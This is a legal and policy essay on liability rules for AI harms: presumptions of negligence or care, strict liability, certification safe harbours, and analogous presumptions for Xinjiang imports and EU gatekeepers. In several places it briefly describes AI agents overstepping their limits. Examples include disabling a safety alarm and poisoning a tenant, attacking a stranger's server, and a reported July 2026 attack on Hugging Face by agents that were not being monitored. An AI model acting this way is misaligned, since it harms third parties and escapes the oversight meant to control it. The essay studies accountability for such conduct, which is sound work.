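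Hiller and Sewell apply the idea to disparate-impact discrimination, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intends it to. A rejected job applicant often cannot find out how the screening software ranked candidates, and under the presumption would not have to. The proposal would probably not help the poisoned tenant, because disabling an alarm is not a decision about an individual.

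Opacity is a weak trigger for the presumption because it makes a flaw harder to find but not necessarily more likely to exist, and it applies to almost every advanced model. Hiller and Sewell reply that such systems have inherent weaknesses, which would justify the presumption if serious flaws are common in the systems it covers. Few developers can fully explain a model's decisions, so the rebuttal would also have to allow evidence other than an explanation. Rane (2026) suggests independent tests on a representative sample of actual uses, with data and code that others can verify. An employer could use such tests to show that its hiring software does not disadvantage a protected group, even if nobody can explain why it ranked one applicant above another.

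Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* would focus on what the system did. If a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The tenant would surely qualify. This relieves the victim of the burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion on the victim. It is not a presumption, because the jury could still find for the developer even if the developer offered no evidence.

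### Weil's proposals and the Rhode Island bill

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would go further. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. His forthcoming article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* argues for strict liability and punitive damages. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance, each for some AI harms. Insurance matters because a company cannot pay damages beyond its assets, so the threat of a larger claim gives it no further reason to be careful. None of these measures is a presumption, since proof of care would not free a developer from strict liability.

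The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) takes a similar approach, without naming Weil. It would make developers liable, however careful they were, when an AI system does something that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult human did it. Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor of an earlier version, said that it focused on harm "that the user never intended" (What's Up Newp, 2025).

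The bill contains one true presumption, which applies to wrongs, such as fraud, that require a particular state of mind. If a person who acted as the system did would probably have had that state of mind, the jury must presume that the system had it too, unless the evidence persuades the jury otherwise. The developer cannot argue that AI systems have no mental states. It could perhaps use the system's logs to show that the system had mistaken a stranger's server for a test machine. But the jury would already have considered much of that evidence when deciding what a person in the same circumstances would have intended, so the evidence may add little as rebuttal.

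Gilrein (2026), writing for the technology industry group TechNet, objects that this presumption treats statistical software as if it had a mind. This seems overstated, because courts already attribute intentions to companies without believing that companies have minds, and the bill needs to attribute intentions to an agent only to sort its conduct into existing legal categories.

The bill has a more serious problem with the burden of proof. The developer is liable only if neither the user nor a company that modified the system intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. The bill does not specify who must prove this, and claimants usually have to prove the conditions of liability. The tenant would then have to prove that the property company was negligent to win against it, and prove the opposite to win against the developer. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the tenant could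 lose both claims. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this problem for modifications by requiring the developer to prove them.

The Rhode Island bill also gives developers a defence that could leave some victims worse off than they are now. A developer escapes liability if it proves that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The previous version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), made this a defence to strict liability only. The 2026 bill extends it to claims under existing law, so a developer that carelessly left out a cheap safeguard might escape an ordinary negligence claim because its agent did no worse than a competent person. The defence also refers to a "covered model", a term that only the 2025 version defined. On 26 March, a committee held the 2026 bill for further study, according to BillTrack50's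 *RI H8052* (2026).

### What due care means without a standard

A legislature could instead presume negligence when a developer's AI agent causes harm, and let the developer rebut the presumption by showing that it took due care. By contrast, the Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026) makes the injured person prove a lack of reasonable care. Either way, a court must decide what reasonable care requires. Courts usually look to regulations and industry custom, but an industry with a handful of leading firms may have no settled custom, or a poor one.

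Courts can instead ask whether a missing precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that requiring human approval before an agent disables a safety device would cost $40,000 and remove a 1 per cent chance of a $20 million accident. The precaution would prevent an average of $200,000 in harm, so leaving it out is careless. This test is hard to apply when the chance of an accident is unknown, as it may be for a new agent.

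Developers may respond to the presumption by producing documents, which are easier to supply than evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose that among 100 developers whose agents have caused this kind of accident, 40 were careful and 60 careless. If 95 per cent of the careful developers and 80 per cent of the careless ones can produce a complete safety file, 38 careful and 48 careless developers will have one, so a developer with a complete file is still more likely than not to have been careless. If 90 per cent of the careful developers and 30 per cent of the careless ones would pass an independent test, 36 careful and 18 careless developers would pass, so a developer who passed would be twice as likely to have been careful as careless.

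A court that treats a complete file as proof of care would therefore excuse 48 careless developers. The file would also become less informative over time, as more of the careless developers learned to produce one. The Future of Life Institute's list of factors for judging a defect partly guards against this. It includes whether people could use a model's controls under realistic conditions and whether independent testers had enough time and access. Complying with a regulation or voluntary standard would not defeat liability by itself. But much of the list still concerns documents, and a judge may find it easier to check that a risk assessment exists than to decide whether it was good.

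Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing what their systems might do. If a developer's test shows that its agent sometimes disables alarms, the result may later prove that the developer knew of the danger. A duty to keep test results does not help if the developer never runs the test. The model bill reduces the incentive to avoid testing by letting a court count inadequate testing against a developer. But a court may not recognise that a test is missing if nobody outside the company has thought of it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating these risks before anyone is hurt.

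Rhode Island's human standard avoids the paperwork problem because it depends on what the agent did. Gilrein argues that the standard is unworkable for general-purpose models, which have no single human equivalent. But the bill applies it only to the job the system was doing when the injury happened, and courts know fairly well what to expect of someone who, for example, looks after a boiler. The objection is stronger for jobs that no human does, such as watching a million bank accounts at once.

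### What strict liability would change

Under full strict liability, courts would not have to decide what due care was. Developers would generally still have an incentive to invest in safety, contrary to Gilrein's claim that strict liability would remove it. A developer that pays for every accident its agents cause still saves $200,000 on average by adding the $40,000 approval step, even if no court would have noticed that the step was missing.

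A better objection to strict liability is that it also makes developers pay for accidents that no sensible precaution would prevent. Suppose a system brings society $30 million in benefits, of which the developer receives $5 million, and unavoidable accidents cost $10 million. Society is $20 million better off with the system, but a developer that had to pay for the accidents would lose $5 million and withdraw it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it better accounts for benefits that go to others. Under negligence, however, the victims in this example would bear the $10 million themselves, as they would under a presumption of negligence that the developer rebutted.

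Other proposals would vary the rule by type of harm. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against applying strict liability to all AI. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal no-fault scheme for some AI harms, modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and no lawsuits under state law. For financial and legal advice, Logue would mostly keep existing duties of care and loyalty, but apply strict liability when a system fails to carry out an instruction properly. This division seems sensible, since a person can lose money even on good advice but should not be injured by a product that works properly.

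### Small firms, open models and contracts

Business groups argue that these rules put the burden on the wrong company. In a letter opposing Rhode Island's 2026 bill, the Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) points out that a model's original developer often cannot see how customers use it and that deployers are often better placed to manage the risks. The coalition also worries about local start-ups. Its letter describes the bill as limited to certain models and to harm to people who were not using them, but those limits come from the 2025 version. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with models fine-tuned from them. The 2026 bill dropped both limits and counts anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer, so small firms have more reason to worry than the letter suggests. Restoring the size limit would address much of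 the business groups' complaint.

Deployers face a different risk under the Future of Life Institute's bill. If the property company's poor supervision helped cause the poisoning, the tenant could collect the whole $2 million from the company, which would then have to pursue a much larger developer for its share. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, would partly address this by letting a deployer ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

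The objection is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Gilrein fears that developers would stop releasing them if they had to pay for harm done by versions they neither know about nor control. The model bill is especially hard on these developers because so many modifications are foreseeable, such as removing a model's safety training. The reply is that the developer chose a kind of release it cannot monitor or reverse, while the injured person had no say in it. This is fair to a large company with a highly capable model. It is much less fair to a university group whose model adds little to what people can already download, and a rule could reasonably let such a developer rebut the presumption by showing this.

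Developers can also use contracts to shift costs. Tschider argues that contractual limits on liability distance the companies that create AI products from the harm they cause and make victims less likely to recover anything. The model bill would void any clause requiring another company in the chain to cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. The software firm could still make the property company cover the software firm's share, unless the software firm counted as a frontier developer. The bill also could not stop developers from raising their prices to cover expected claims, but customers could at least infer something about the risk from a higher price.

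### Federal bills and the California lawsuit

The Trump administration has made these questions more urgent by presenting liability as an alternative to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better. On 9 October the administration's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences. But *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law clearly covers rogue agents. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the gaps are especially large for model developers. If the government relies on lawsuits instead of rules, how much protection people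 get depends largely on who bears the burden of proof.

Two federal proposals from the autumn address these gaps, and accounts of both describe liability without mentioning a presumption. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents. A law could do that either by shifting the burden of proof or by declaring that developers owe strangers a duty of care. With only a duty of care, the tenant would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

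Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. In criminal cases, prosecutors could not rely on a presumption that the developer had to disprove, because the US Constitution requires them to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

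California has already sued OpenAI under existing law. The suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). OpenAI trained the agents and ran the test itself, so it cannot blame a customer or another party that modified them. The dispute will probably centre on what OpenAI should have foreseen and done.

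California can use OpenAI's admission that it had underestimated the model, and so had not been monitoring it, to show that a basic precaution was missing. OpenAI can use the same admission to argue that it did not foresee the attack. A presumption of negligence would require OpenAI to prove that its mistake was reasonable, whereas California must otherwise prove that it was unreasonable. The state at least has lawyers, investigators and METR's published account of the attack, which is far more than the poisoned tenant would have.

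## Laws that presume reasonable care from compliance

Under some laws, if a firm follows stated steps, such as testing a system and documenting the results, a court or regulator presumes that it was careful or that it met its legal duties. Anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise, whereas a presumption of negligence puts the burden of proof on the firm. The aim is to reward firms for taking precautions without fully protecting one that follows the steps but is careless anyway.

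### What Colorado offered in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the best-known American example, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The term means unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as age, race or disability. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's access to necessities such as work, credit, housing or health care.

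To earn a presumption of reasonable care, a firm had to carry out the law's other duties and follow any rules the attorney general added. These were the main duties:

| Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Give deployers documents on the system's uses, training data, limitations and testing for discrimination | Run a risk management programme |
| Publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it manages their risks | Assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial modification |
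| Warn the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination | Tell people that AI is involved, give reasons for an adverse decision and offer an appeal |

Read literally, the condition for the presumption was circular. A firm had to comply with the whole section, including the duty of reasonable care, so it would have had to show that it had used reasonable care before a court presumed that it had. Courts would surely have applied the condition only to the other duties.

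Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so only the attorney general could rebut the presumption. Suppose a bank completed every assessment and sent every notice, but its own analysts found that the system rejected applicants over 60 far more often than younger ones with the same finances, and the bank did nothing. The attorney general could accept that the paperwork was complete and still use the findings to prove that the bank had not used reasonable care.

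The presumption added less than it seemed to, because an enforcer who accuses a firm of carelessness normally has to prove it anyway. Colorado's evidence rules follow the federal pattern, so the presumption shifted only the burden of production, which the attorney general already bore. A firm that skipped the steps lost the presumption, but skipping them also broke the law. The presumption therefore mattered only when a firm had followed every step and the attorney general still thought it careless, and even then the attorney general had to prove roughly what any enforcer would.

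The presumption was probably valuable as a signal. Judges might have treated complete documentation as strong evidence of care, and the attorney general might have looked for easier targets. To give firms stronger protection, the legislature could have raised the rebuttal standard, for example by requiring clear and convincing evidence of carelessness.

A separate defence protected firms more, because it excused actual violations. To qualify, a firm had to prove that it had discovered and cured a violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by NIST, the US standards agency, together with an international standard for managing AI. Byte Back (2024), a law firm's privacy blog, said the presumption and the defence were meant to encourage firms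 to reduce risks early. The defence seems better suited to that purpose, because it gave firms a reason to look for faults, which liability can otherwise discourage.

Neither protection applied outside the attorney general's own enforcement actions. A rejected job applicant who sued under civil rights law could have ignored both.

### Repeal before the law took effect

No firm ever used the presumption, because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. When Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024, he complained of its complexity and asked for changes. The legislature delayed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI then challenged the law in federal court, and the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Polis signed the replacement on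 14 May 2026.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It removes the duty of reasonable care, and with it the presumption of reasonable care, as well as the risk programmes and impact assessments. A deployer must instead tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Complying with the new law is not a defence under any other law.

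Firms instead get 60 days to cure a violation before facing a lawsuit. This applies until 2030, and only if the attorney general thinks the violation can be cured and the firm did not break the law knowingly or repeatedly. A cure period is simpler than a presumption and depends on the firm fixing the problem. But a firm may wait for the attorney general to notice a violation before fixing it.

The new law may also produce a presumption that works against firms. A firm falls under the law when technology "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general may adopt presumptions about when that happens. The draft rules of October 2026 contain one such presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state to narrow it to the statutory standard.

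Crenshaw also objected to the state's response to firms that wanted more time. The attorney general's department had said only that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this does not bind future decisions. The complaint is reasonable, because a firm can plan around a written presumption much more easily than around an official's stated intentions.

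### Texas presumes care without asking for anything

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, also contains a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, but sets no conditions for it. When the attorney general sues for penalties, the court presumes the defendant used the care the act requires, whether or not the defendant tested or documented anything.

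The purpose of this presumption is unclear. The act's main prohibitions require intent, such as developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to harm themselves. A discriminatory effect alone does not prove that intent, so the attorney general has to prove much more than carelessness. An earlier Texas bill imposed a duty of care like Colorado's, and the presumption is probably left over from that version.

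In Texas, following a risk framework can help a firm qualify for a separate defence, but it does not earn the presumption of reasonable care. The defence is available only to a firm that discovers its own violation. The firm qualifies if it found the violation through feedback, through testing or by following a state agency's guidelines. If it found the violation through internal review, it must also have substantially complied with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised risk framework.

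### European standards and the code of practice

Article 40 of the EU AI Act ties the presumption much more closely to technical work. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a high-risk system that meets it is presumed to conform to the Act's requirements, but only to those the standard covers. If a standard covers record-keeping but not accuracy, the provider still has to show by other means that its system is accurate enough.

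A national authority can rebut the presumption by showing that the system does not meet the standard, or that it fails a legal requirement despite meeting it. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to the standard, and the Commission can then remove it from the list. Removing a bad standard deals with the problem for all firms at once, whereas an American court could only decide that one firm's compliance was not enough.

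Providers have good reasons to use the standards. The Act's requirements are broad, and engineers can work more easily from a detailed standard than from a demand for "appropriate" accuracy. For some biometric systems, a provider that applies the standards in full can also assess its own product instead of using an outside assessor.

Firms cannot use this presumption until the standards are written, and the standards have been late. In 2023 the Commission asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A draft on quality management was the first to reach public consultation, in October 2025. The delay was a main reason for postponing the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027.

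The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, has a weaker legal effect. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but under the Act only standards carry a presumption of conformity. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a provider that signs has an agreed format for showing compliance but still has to show it. A provider that rejects the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

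| Law | What the firm must do | What the authority presumes | Role of a framework or standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Carry out the law's other duties | Reasonable care | A guide for deployers' risk programmes and a condition of a separate defence |
| Texas | Nothing | Reasonable care | Part of a separate defence for violations a firm finds itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 40 | Meet a listed standard | Conformity with the requirements it covers | The standard is the trigger |

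### Private certification in return for protection

Governments could also let private bodies decide which firms receive legal protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one, undergo yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, it would have a safe harbour from tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) when other people misuse its models.

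The protection would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or a developer's own use of its models. Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if, for example, a model escapes from one of its tests and defrauds people. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was close to that example, so certification would not have protected OpenAI from a claim over the attack.

Ball's main argument is that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and a developer cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. If the question were left to lawsuits, judges and juries without expertise would also set the first standards. The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks, because a telephone company does not help the fraudster write the script. A developer can train its model to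 refuse and can watch for suspicious requests, and Ball lists both kinds of safeguard among the tasks for which only a developer could take primary responsibility.

Ball also considers weaker forms of protection. Suppose criminals use a certified model in a cyberattack, and the developer was careless but not grossly negligent. The table shows what victims could recover from the developer, using Ball's example of a $500 million threshold.

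| Form of protection | Damage of $100 million | Damage of $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Full safe harbour | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safe harbour below the threshold, presumption of care above it | Nothing | Damages, if they prove carelessness |
| Safe harbour below the threshold, no protection above it | Nothing | Damages, if they prove carelessness |
| Presumption of care for all claims | Damages, if they prove carelessness | Damages, if they prove carelessness |

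The two threshold versions give the same results because people who sue for negligence have to prove carelessness anyway. As in Colorado, a presumption of care would help the developer only if it raised the standard of proof or persuaded judges to give the certificate extra weight. Ball expects some developers to decline to take part if they were offered only a presumption. They would have good reason to, since they would pay for audits and get little legal protection.

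A threshold also means that a small difference in damage can decide whether victims can sue. If an attack did $490 million of damage, the victims would get nothing from the developer, but at $510 million they could sue. Both sides would dispute the estimate, which Ball concedes a neutral third party would have to make before any lawsuit. There is still a case for some threshold, because a full safe harbour gives a certified developer less financial reason to prevent the largest harms, which Ball's scheme is mainly meant to prevent.

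California has set up part of such a system. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. Under an earlier version, certification could have protected developers in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes it as setting criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and does not mention protection from lawsuits.

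A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out certain audits that check whether firms have the internal controls state law requires. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that separate Californian rules would add to a patchwork while national and international standards were still developing.

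Without legal protection, developers have less reason to seek voluntary certification. They might still want it to reassure customers, and Ball expects reputation to matter a great deal to firms that sell AI to regulated industries. Virginia may yet try a different arrangement. According to PRIA, a policy-tracking service, its legislature ordered a study, due in November 2026, of a framework for verification organisations.

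### Certifiers that compete by being lenient

If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a certifier can win business by requiring less of them. Ball proposes letting the government commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then avoid a lax certifier, because another client's accident could end its own protection.

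The threat of revocation deters developers from choosing a lenient certifier only if it outweighs the savings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict certifier costs a developer $10 million a year in fees, tests and delays, a lenient one costs $2 million, and losing protection would cost $100 million. The lenient certifier saves $8 million a year, so it is cheaper overall unless it raises the yearly chance of revocation by more than 8 percentage points. A commission that acts only after a major accident would probably revoke licences much less often than that.

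The threat to revoke a certifier's licence may also be hard to carry out. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one certifier might cover half of them, and revoking its licence would expose all those firms to lawsuits at once. Officials might hesitate to do this for anything less than a disaster. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. The commission would also need milder penalties, such as fines or a bond that a certifier forfeits if it does poor work.

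The United States has tried something similar for children's privacy online. The Federal Trade Commission approves private programmes, and websites that follow an approved programme's rules count as complying with the federal rules. It approved the first programme in 2001 and first removed one in 2021, after raising concerns that the programme had not monitored its members properly. One removal in two decades could mean either that the programmes did their job well or that the regulator rarely checked them.

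Other evidence suggests that private certifiers can be unreliable. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, so a court that presumed good conduct from the seal would often have been wrong. Dubious sites had more to gain from the seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised.

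Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make audits more truthful. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories usually hired their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Measuring emissions is easier than judging an AI model, but the conflict of interest is the same. Ball's proposal lets developers choose their certifier because competition is meant to improve the standards, so it would have to rely on spot checks and revocation instead.

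### Certainty against box-ticking

The best argument for presuming care from compliance is that it gives companies certainty. A small company that buys hiring software cannot easily work out what a court will consider reasonable, but it can follow a list of required steps. The list also gives firms a reason to adopt good practices before anyone is hurt, and it can produce records that a regulator would otherwise struggle to get.

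But the presumption is only as reliable as the connection between the required steps and actual safety. Most of Colorado's steps produced documents. Like a developer's safety file in a negligence case, these are weak evidence of care because careless firms can produce them too. An independent test for discrimination would have been a better trigger for the presumption.

Industry influence makes this worse because companies employ many of the people who understand AI well enough to write standards for it, and they benefit when those standards require steps they already follow. Regulators need this expertise, but they can keep the final decision, as the Commission does when it chooses whether to list a standard.

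Standards in this field also go out of date quickly. Colorado and Texas both referred to the latest version of NIST's frameworks so that updates would apply automatically, but that does not help if the latest version is old. NIST published its main AI framework in January 2023 and its generative AI profile in July 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. A firm could follow both and still miss the dangers of an agent with access to its customers' bank accounts. Ball hopes that competing private bodies would update their standards faster than a government could. This is plausible, although a certifier that raises its standards first may lose clients to the others.

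The closest precedent for these laws is in cybersecurity. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, and Utah and other states have passed similar laws. The company has to prove that it qualifies, so these defences are not presumptions of care. Courts seem to have had few chances to apply them, and there is no good evidence yet on whether they have reduced breaches.

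The evidence is better on a narrower kind of protection. Many American states exempt companies from having to announce the loss of personal data if the data were encrypted. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker's *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011) found no fall in publicly reported data losses where hospitals used encryption software, and a rise in losses from insider fraud and missing equipment. Hospitals that encrypt may differ from others in ways that explain part of this, but encryption also doesn't stop an employee who has the password. A hospital that installed it and then relaxed its other precautions could end up less safe while still meeting the condition for the exemption.

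## How rebuttable presumptions have worked for forced-labour imports and digital gatekeepers

Most presumptions about AI are too new to judge, but two from outside AI have a longer record. Since June 2022 the United States has presumed that goods from the Chinese region of Xinjiang involve forced labour, and since May 2023 the European Union has presumed that a company with a very large online platform is a "gatekeeper" with special duties. Both presumptions affect companies with the money and the motive to look for weaknesses in them.

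### Two ways to get goods released

Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act almost unanimously in December 2021. It had found credible evidence that the Chinese government was systematically forcing people in Xinjiang to work, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*. A 1930 law already banned imports made with forced labour, but officials needed some evidence against particular goods before they could hold them. Under the new Act, they don't need that evidence if the goods come wholly or partly from Xinjiang, or from a company on an official list. The importer must then prove "by clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labour went into the goods, according to the Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force (2024), the group of US agencies behind the policy. Enos points out in *Strengthening Implementation of the Uyghur Forced Labor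 Prevention Act* that the United States had used a rebuttable presumption like this before, in a 2017 sanctions law that covers goods made by North Korean workers.

When Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, stops a shipment, the importer can dispute the trigger by showing that nothing in the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company, so the law does not apply. Or it can accept that the goods have such a link and seek an exception by rebutting the presumed fact. To get an exception, it must also have followed official guidance on checking suppliers and answered all of CBP's questions. CBP must report its decision on the exception to Congress.

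To show that the law does not apply, an importer of solar panels needs invoices and production records for every stage, from the quartz through the purified silicon, wafers and cells to the finished panel. This is laborious but possible if the silicon came from Germany. If it came from Xinjiang, the importer has to prove that the workers there were free to refuse the job. Hardly any honest evidence could meet that standard, because workers cannot speak safely to an inspector in a region under such heavy surveillance, and several large auditing firms stopped working there in 2020.

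No public count of exceptions seems to exist, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) points out that CBP's figures do not separate the two kinds of release. In the Act's first years, lawyers who advise importers generally reported that CBP had granted no exceptions. If that is still roughly true, the presumption is in practice a ban on goods from Xinjiang, and importers contest only where their goods came from. Congress may well have wanted this, since an importer can usually buy the same material elsewhere.

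### What the customs figures show

By December 2023, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had stopped 6,315 shipments, according to its *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023). It had released 43 per cent of them, denied entry to 40 per cent and not yet decided on the rest. Importers of electronics, the category that included solar panels, did better and got 60 per cent of their stopped shipments released, according to CBP's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2024).

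The release rate then fell sharply. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that CBP stopped about 7,325 shipments in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before, and released only about 6.5 per cent of them. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), gives figures covering that year and the following seven months.

| Period | Stopped | Released | Denied entry | Value |
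|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to December 2023 | 6,315 | 2,724 | 2,547 | $2.2 billion |
| June 2022 to September 2024, electronics only | 4,856 | 2,916 | 1,271 | $3.0 billion |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | About 7,325 | About 480 | Not given | Not given |
| October 2024 to April 2026 | 17,651 | Not given | 10,959 | $295 million |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026) gives a total of just over 18,000 shipments, worth $3.81 billion, from 2022 to the end of 2025. If CBP stopped 17,651 shipments between October 2024 and April 2026, it must have stopped many thousands in the last four months of that period or changed what it counts as a shipment. CBP updated its public dashboard in 2026, so the older and newer counts may not be comparable.

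The average value of a shipment fell from about $349,000 in the first row to about $17,000 in the last, which is too large a drop for a change of definition to explain. According to Reuters, solar panels made up the vast majority of the value that CBP had stopped, and the delays held up solar projects and led companies to furlough workers. By 2025 CBP was mostly stopping much cheaper cargo.

This probably explains part of the lower release rate. If tracing a supply chain costs $50,000 in lawyers and documents, an importer will pay it to get $349,000 worth of panels released but not $17,000 worth of car parts. It will abandon the parts or send them elsewhere, whether or not anyone was forced to make them. A high rate of denials therefore does not show that CBP has become better at finding forced labour. In Hay and Spier's model, a party's silence is a sign that its evidence is bad, but an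 importer may stay silent only because the goods are worth less than the cost of proving its case.

The number of stops also depends on how actively CBP looks for violations. The Capitol Forum's *Trump's U.S. Customs Border Patrol Reduced Policing Forced Labor Violations* found 40 per cent fewer stops between March and July 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) describes a quiet year followed by a burst of activity in June 2026. Neither change is strong evidence of how many people in Xinjiang were being forced to work.

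### Goods that take another route

A supplier can escape the presumption by hiding where its materials came from. In *Laundering Cotton* (2021), Laura Murphy and colleagues at Sheffield Hallam University traced Xinjiang cotton to garment makers that supplied well-known Western brands from countries such as Indonesia, Bangladesh and Vietnam. These trade routes existed before the Act. The Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force (2025) acknowledges that efforts to hide the origin of goods continue.

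Laboratory tests offer more direct evidence, because cotton carries a chemical signature of the place where it grew. In 2024 two testing companies, Stratum Reservoir and Applied DNA Sciences, reported that they had found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19 per cent of the 822 products they tested, more than half of which had labels claiming American cotton. The companies sell such tests and did not take a random sample of American imports, so the true share could be quite different. But the result shows that paper records of origin can be false, much as chip designers' datasheets can.

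Other suppliers obey the law without changing much. In *Over-Exposed* (2023), Alan Crawford and Laura Murphy found that some large solar manufacturers had created a supply chain free of Xinjiang materials for the American market but still used those materials in their other products. A manufacturer that gets 40 per cent of its silicon from Xinjiang and sells 30 per cent of its panels in the United States can make its American panels with the other silicon and buy as much from Xinjiang as before. CBP would be right to release every American shipment, but no worker would be better off. The law has more effect when American demand exceeds the supply free of Xinjiang materials, or when other countries adopt similar rules.

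In *Testimony of Louisa Greve for House Oversight Hearing*, Greve warned that other countries could become "dumping grounds" for the goods that America turns away. She also criticised how slowly the list of companies had grown and the lack of public data on imports by road, rail and air. These gaps limit what trade statistics can establish. By value, most of the goods that CBP stopped in the first two years arrived from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, not China. That might reflect deliberate rerouting, but those countries also had large solar factories that had long used Chinese materials. New tariffs and the recovery from the pandemic were also changing this trade. A fall in imports with a declared link to Xinjiang is good evidence that importers responded to the Act, but it cannot show whether production with forced labour fell.

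### When a platform counts as a gatekeeper

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers companies whose online services stand between businesses and their customers. Those designated as gatekeepers must follow rules against practices that shut out rivals or exploit the businesses that depend on them. A company must meet three requirements to be a gatekeeper, and the law presumes that it meets each one if it reaches the numerical thresholds for that requirement.

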